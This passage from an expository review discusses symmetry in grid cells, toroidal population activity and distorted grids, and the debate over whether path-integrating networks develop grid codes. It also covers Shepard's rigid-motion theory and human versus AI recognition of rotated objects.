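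This update rule has shift symmetry, so an animal that learned it in one part of the corridor could use it to keep count in the rest.

There is also causal evidence that animals use grid cells for tracking. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment by Gil and colleagues in which removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact. The animals became worse at working out their position by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration.

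### A torus in the activity of grid cells

When an animal moves far enough in either of two directions, a module returns to the same pattern of activity. The set of all the module's patterns should therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which can be circled in two independent directions.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this in three rats. They recorded from six modules and used 65 to 149 cells from each in the main analysis. The activity of a module at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per cell, so a recording gives a cloud of points. They reduced each cloud to six dimensions, placed a ball around every point, gradually enlarged the balls, and noted which holes lasted longest. A torus should give one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules gave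 this result while the rats foraged in an open box, and none of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data produced holes that lasted as long.

The torus appeared in five of the six modules during dreaming sleep and in four during deep sleep, so it doesn't simply reflect what the rats were sensing. Cells also kept roughly the same places on the torus when the rats moved from the box to a wheel-shaped track. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same shape in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed in place. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the connections between grid cells keep the activity on the torus.

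Still, counting holes is a weak test of symmetry, because a dented doughnut has the same holes as a perfect one. The analysis would find a torus even if equal steps by the rat moved the activity by unequal amounts. The shifted copies within each module are more direct evidence of shift symmetry. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in whether the torus appears, which also complicates the method.

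### Distorted grids in irregular rooms

The regular pattern of grid cells depends on the room. In 2015, Krupic and colleagues recorded grid cells in a square box and then in a trapezoid. According to *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, the patterns became less regular in the trapezoid, most of all at its narrow end. *Distorting the metric fabric of the cognitive map* reports that rotating a square box also strongly influenced the grid's orientation.

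Even a rectangular room can distort the grid pattern in which grid cells fire. *Symmetries and asymmetries in the neural encoding of 3D space* describes how slightly stretching a familiar box stretches the grid too, removing some of its symmetries.

These distortions are consistent with the torus. Gardner and colleagues found that the torus survived on the wheel-shaped track even though the grids there were irregular, and they suggest that the distortion lies in how physical space maps onto the torus. But an animal's world model includes that mapping. If a stride near the narrow wall moves the activity further across the torus than the same stride near the wide wall, the whole model lacks the shift symmetry of open space, even if the torus itself is regular.

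A room with walls isn't fully symmetric under shifts, so some distortion of the grid pattern might be useful. Krupic, Bauza and colleagues (2014), in *How environment geometry affects grid cell symmetry*, reproduced their observations with a model in which place-like inputs compete with inputs from the room's boundaries. In this model, a grid is regular only when the boundaries allow it.

### Do networks that track position develop grids?

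Researchers can test whether tracking produces the grid code by training artificial networks on path integration alone. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, trained recurrent networks to follow a simulated animal around a square arena. The networks received the animal's velocity and had to produce the activity of place cells, neurons that fire at particular places.

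The networks learned square patterns when each target cell had a broad bump of activity around its place, and irregular patterns when a ring of inhibition surrounded each bump. Hexagonal grids appeared when the networks also had to keep their firing rates from going below zero.

The theory explains the role of the surround by splitting the targets into waves. In one dimension, take a bump of height 1 and width 1, and subtract a bump of height 1/2 and width 2. Up to a constant, the strength of a wave with frequency k is

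e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

This is zero at k = 0, peaks near k = 0.96 and then falls again, so the target favours a pattern that repeats about every 6.5 widths. Without the subtracted bump, only the first term remains, and it is largest at k = 0, which means no repetition. In two dimensions, the favoured waves can point in any direction, and the requirement that rates not be negative favours combining three of them into a hexagonal pattern.

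In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argue that these choices, not path integration, produce the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, targets and settings. Most learned to track position accurately, but fewer than 10% of those that did had possible grid-like units. This count was generous, because a network needed only one unit with a high enough score to be included. The search also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the share doesn't apply to networks in general and, if anything, is probably too high.

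Networks trained to output coordinates or plain bumps never developed grids. Grids developed only in networks whose targets had a particular kind of surround, and the width of the target bumps set the grid spacing, as the wave calculation predicts. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells several bumps of different widths, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as well but no longer developed grids.

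Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids robustly emerge exactly when their theory predicts. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the theory describes the targets, not path integration. They found that grids appeared only occasionally, even within the range of settings the theory allows.

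Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question. Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments include a network that does no path integration but still learns hexagonal grids from the same kind of target. Those targets cover the arena with identical, shifted bumps, so the training objective already contains shift symmetry. These networks are symmetry-aware by the definitions used for other learners.

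#### What tracking does contribute

Path integration may still explain why grid cells' patterns line up. In Dorrell and Whittington's review, models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal patterns, but some cells' patterns are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others. Adding path integration aligns the patterns so that they are shifted copies of one another, which lets one update rule work everywhere.

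Some of these models impose the symmetry directly, though. Like the Homomorphism Autoencoder, they update the code with one matrix for each movement, and that matrix has to work from every position. Standard recurrent networks can develop aligned grids without this constraint, but in those that researchers have examined, other units with striped patterns do the tracking, and the networks can track position without their grid units.

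A network can also have shift symmetry without grid cells. For example, a network that stores its position as two coordinates and adds each movement to them has perfect shift symmetry. A grid score therefore can't replace a measurement of equivariance error.

Sorscher and colleagues also tested tracking in unfamiliar space by removing a wall of the arena after training and letting the simulated animal walk out. In an earlier network by Banino and colleagues, activity usually froze at its boundary values. Networks trained with a little weight decay kept tracking well beyond the wall. Forbidding negative firing rates made the grids more regular, but the improvement in tracking outside the arena came from weight decay. Weight decay also led the modular addition network to its symmetric method, so pressure towards small weights may help networks extend a rule beyond their training data.

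### Shepard and the geometry of rigid motion

Beginning in 1984, the psychologist Roger Shepard made the much broader claim that people have internalised the geometry of rigid motion through evolution, and so perceive moving objects according to rules that match the symmetries of space. His *Perceptual-Cognitive Universals as Reflections of the World*, published with critical responses in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2001, states the claim mathematically. Three numbers give an object's position and three give its orientation, so each pose is a point in a six-dimensional space. The group of rigid motions and the object's own symmetries determine the shape of this space, and the simplest motion between two poses is a shortest path through it.

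Shepard's main evidence came from apparent motion. When a screen shows an object in one pose and then in another, people often see it move between the two, although nothing on the screen moves. Suppose a bar appears at (0, 0) and then at (2, 0), rotated 90° anticlockwise. It could slide along a straight line while spinning, but a single rotation about the point (1, 1) would also get it there, along an arc that dips to about (1, −0.41). Both paths keep the bar rigid, but the arc is simpler in the geometry of rigid motion, and his theory predicts that people will tend to see the arc.

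The object's symmetry also affects which rotation is shortest. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so turning it 80 degrees gives the same second image as turning it 10 degrees the other way.

In one of the responses, *Internalization* (2001), Kubovy and Epstein accept that this geometry applies to perceived motion but deny that Shepard has shown that the mind contains it. A thrown ball follows a parabola without containing its equation, and a perceived path could likewise fit a geometric rule that the brain doesn't represent. Similarly, an observer may be able to describe a regulator with a model that the regulator doesn't contain.

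Another difficulty is that similar rules might apply to apparent motion that isn't rigid, such as changes of shape. The preference for rigid motion would then be one case of a general preference for simple paths, and we would have less reason to see it as an adaptation to rigid objects. Apparent motion also tests how people fill in the gap between two images they have seen, which is easier than predicting what an object will do next.

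### Recognising objects in unusual poses

Recognising rotated objects allows a more direct comparison between people and artificial networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and Perin (2024) found that people did this very well, while several leading vision networks of the time and the general-purpose models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did poorly. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and also did very well. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

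When people saw the images only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks. Ollikka and colleagues infer that recognising an unusual pose takes additional mental processing, which is evidence against the idea that human vision is invariant to rotation from the first glance. People might do something like mentally turning the object to a familiar pose, similar to the programs that rotate an input to a standard pose before making a prediction. The experiment doesn't identify the process, but it probably differs from the networks' process, because people made different errors from the networks even when they had little time.

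The comparison also doesn't control for orbit coverage. Adults have handled and walked around thousands of objects, and may have seen some of the tested objects in similar poses. A human version of Perin and Deny's digit experiment would have to use unfamiliar objects and show them to people only in chosen poses before the test.

### Evolution, development and learning

Each of these symmetries could have come from evolution, from the way a brain grows, or from an individual's experience. Only learning from experience is much like training a network that has no built-in symmetry. Evolution is closer to choosing an architecture, and growth to building it.

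Evolution probably shaped much of the insect compass. The brain structure that contains it is found in all insect species, according to *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) compared models of the fly and locust circuits. The wiring differed, but both could hold and move a bump of activity. The fly's circuit responded faster to turns, while the locust's tolerated more noise. Selection for accurate tracking may therefore have preserved a symmetric design, as Ruffini's argument about brains suggests, but it could also have preserved whatever design an early ancestor happened to have.

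Development could produce symmetry without any experience of space if growing neurons followed the same local wiring rule everywhere. The title of a 2024 conference abstract, cited in *Vector Quantization in the Brain* (2025), reports the "experience-independent emergence" of ring and torus shapes in the entorhinal cortex. If that result holds up, grid cells would be poor evidence that learning to track produces symmetry. Gardner and colleagues leave open whether the connections behind the torus were laid out in advance or learned, because their rats were adults that already knew the box well.

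Studying trained networks can't settle this question for the brain. Sorscher and colleagues say that their training procedure isn't meant to show how grid cells develop, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues conclude in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. A better test would be to raise animals with restricted experience of space, for example without ever letting them walk in certain directions, and then check whether their grid cells respond to movement in those directions as they do to movement in others.

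In one of the recordings, learning clearly reduces symmetry. When a familiar box is stretched, the grid stretches with it, because the animal has quickly learned to associate the box's walls with particular places on the grid.
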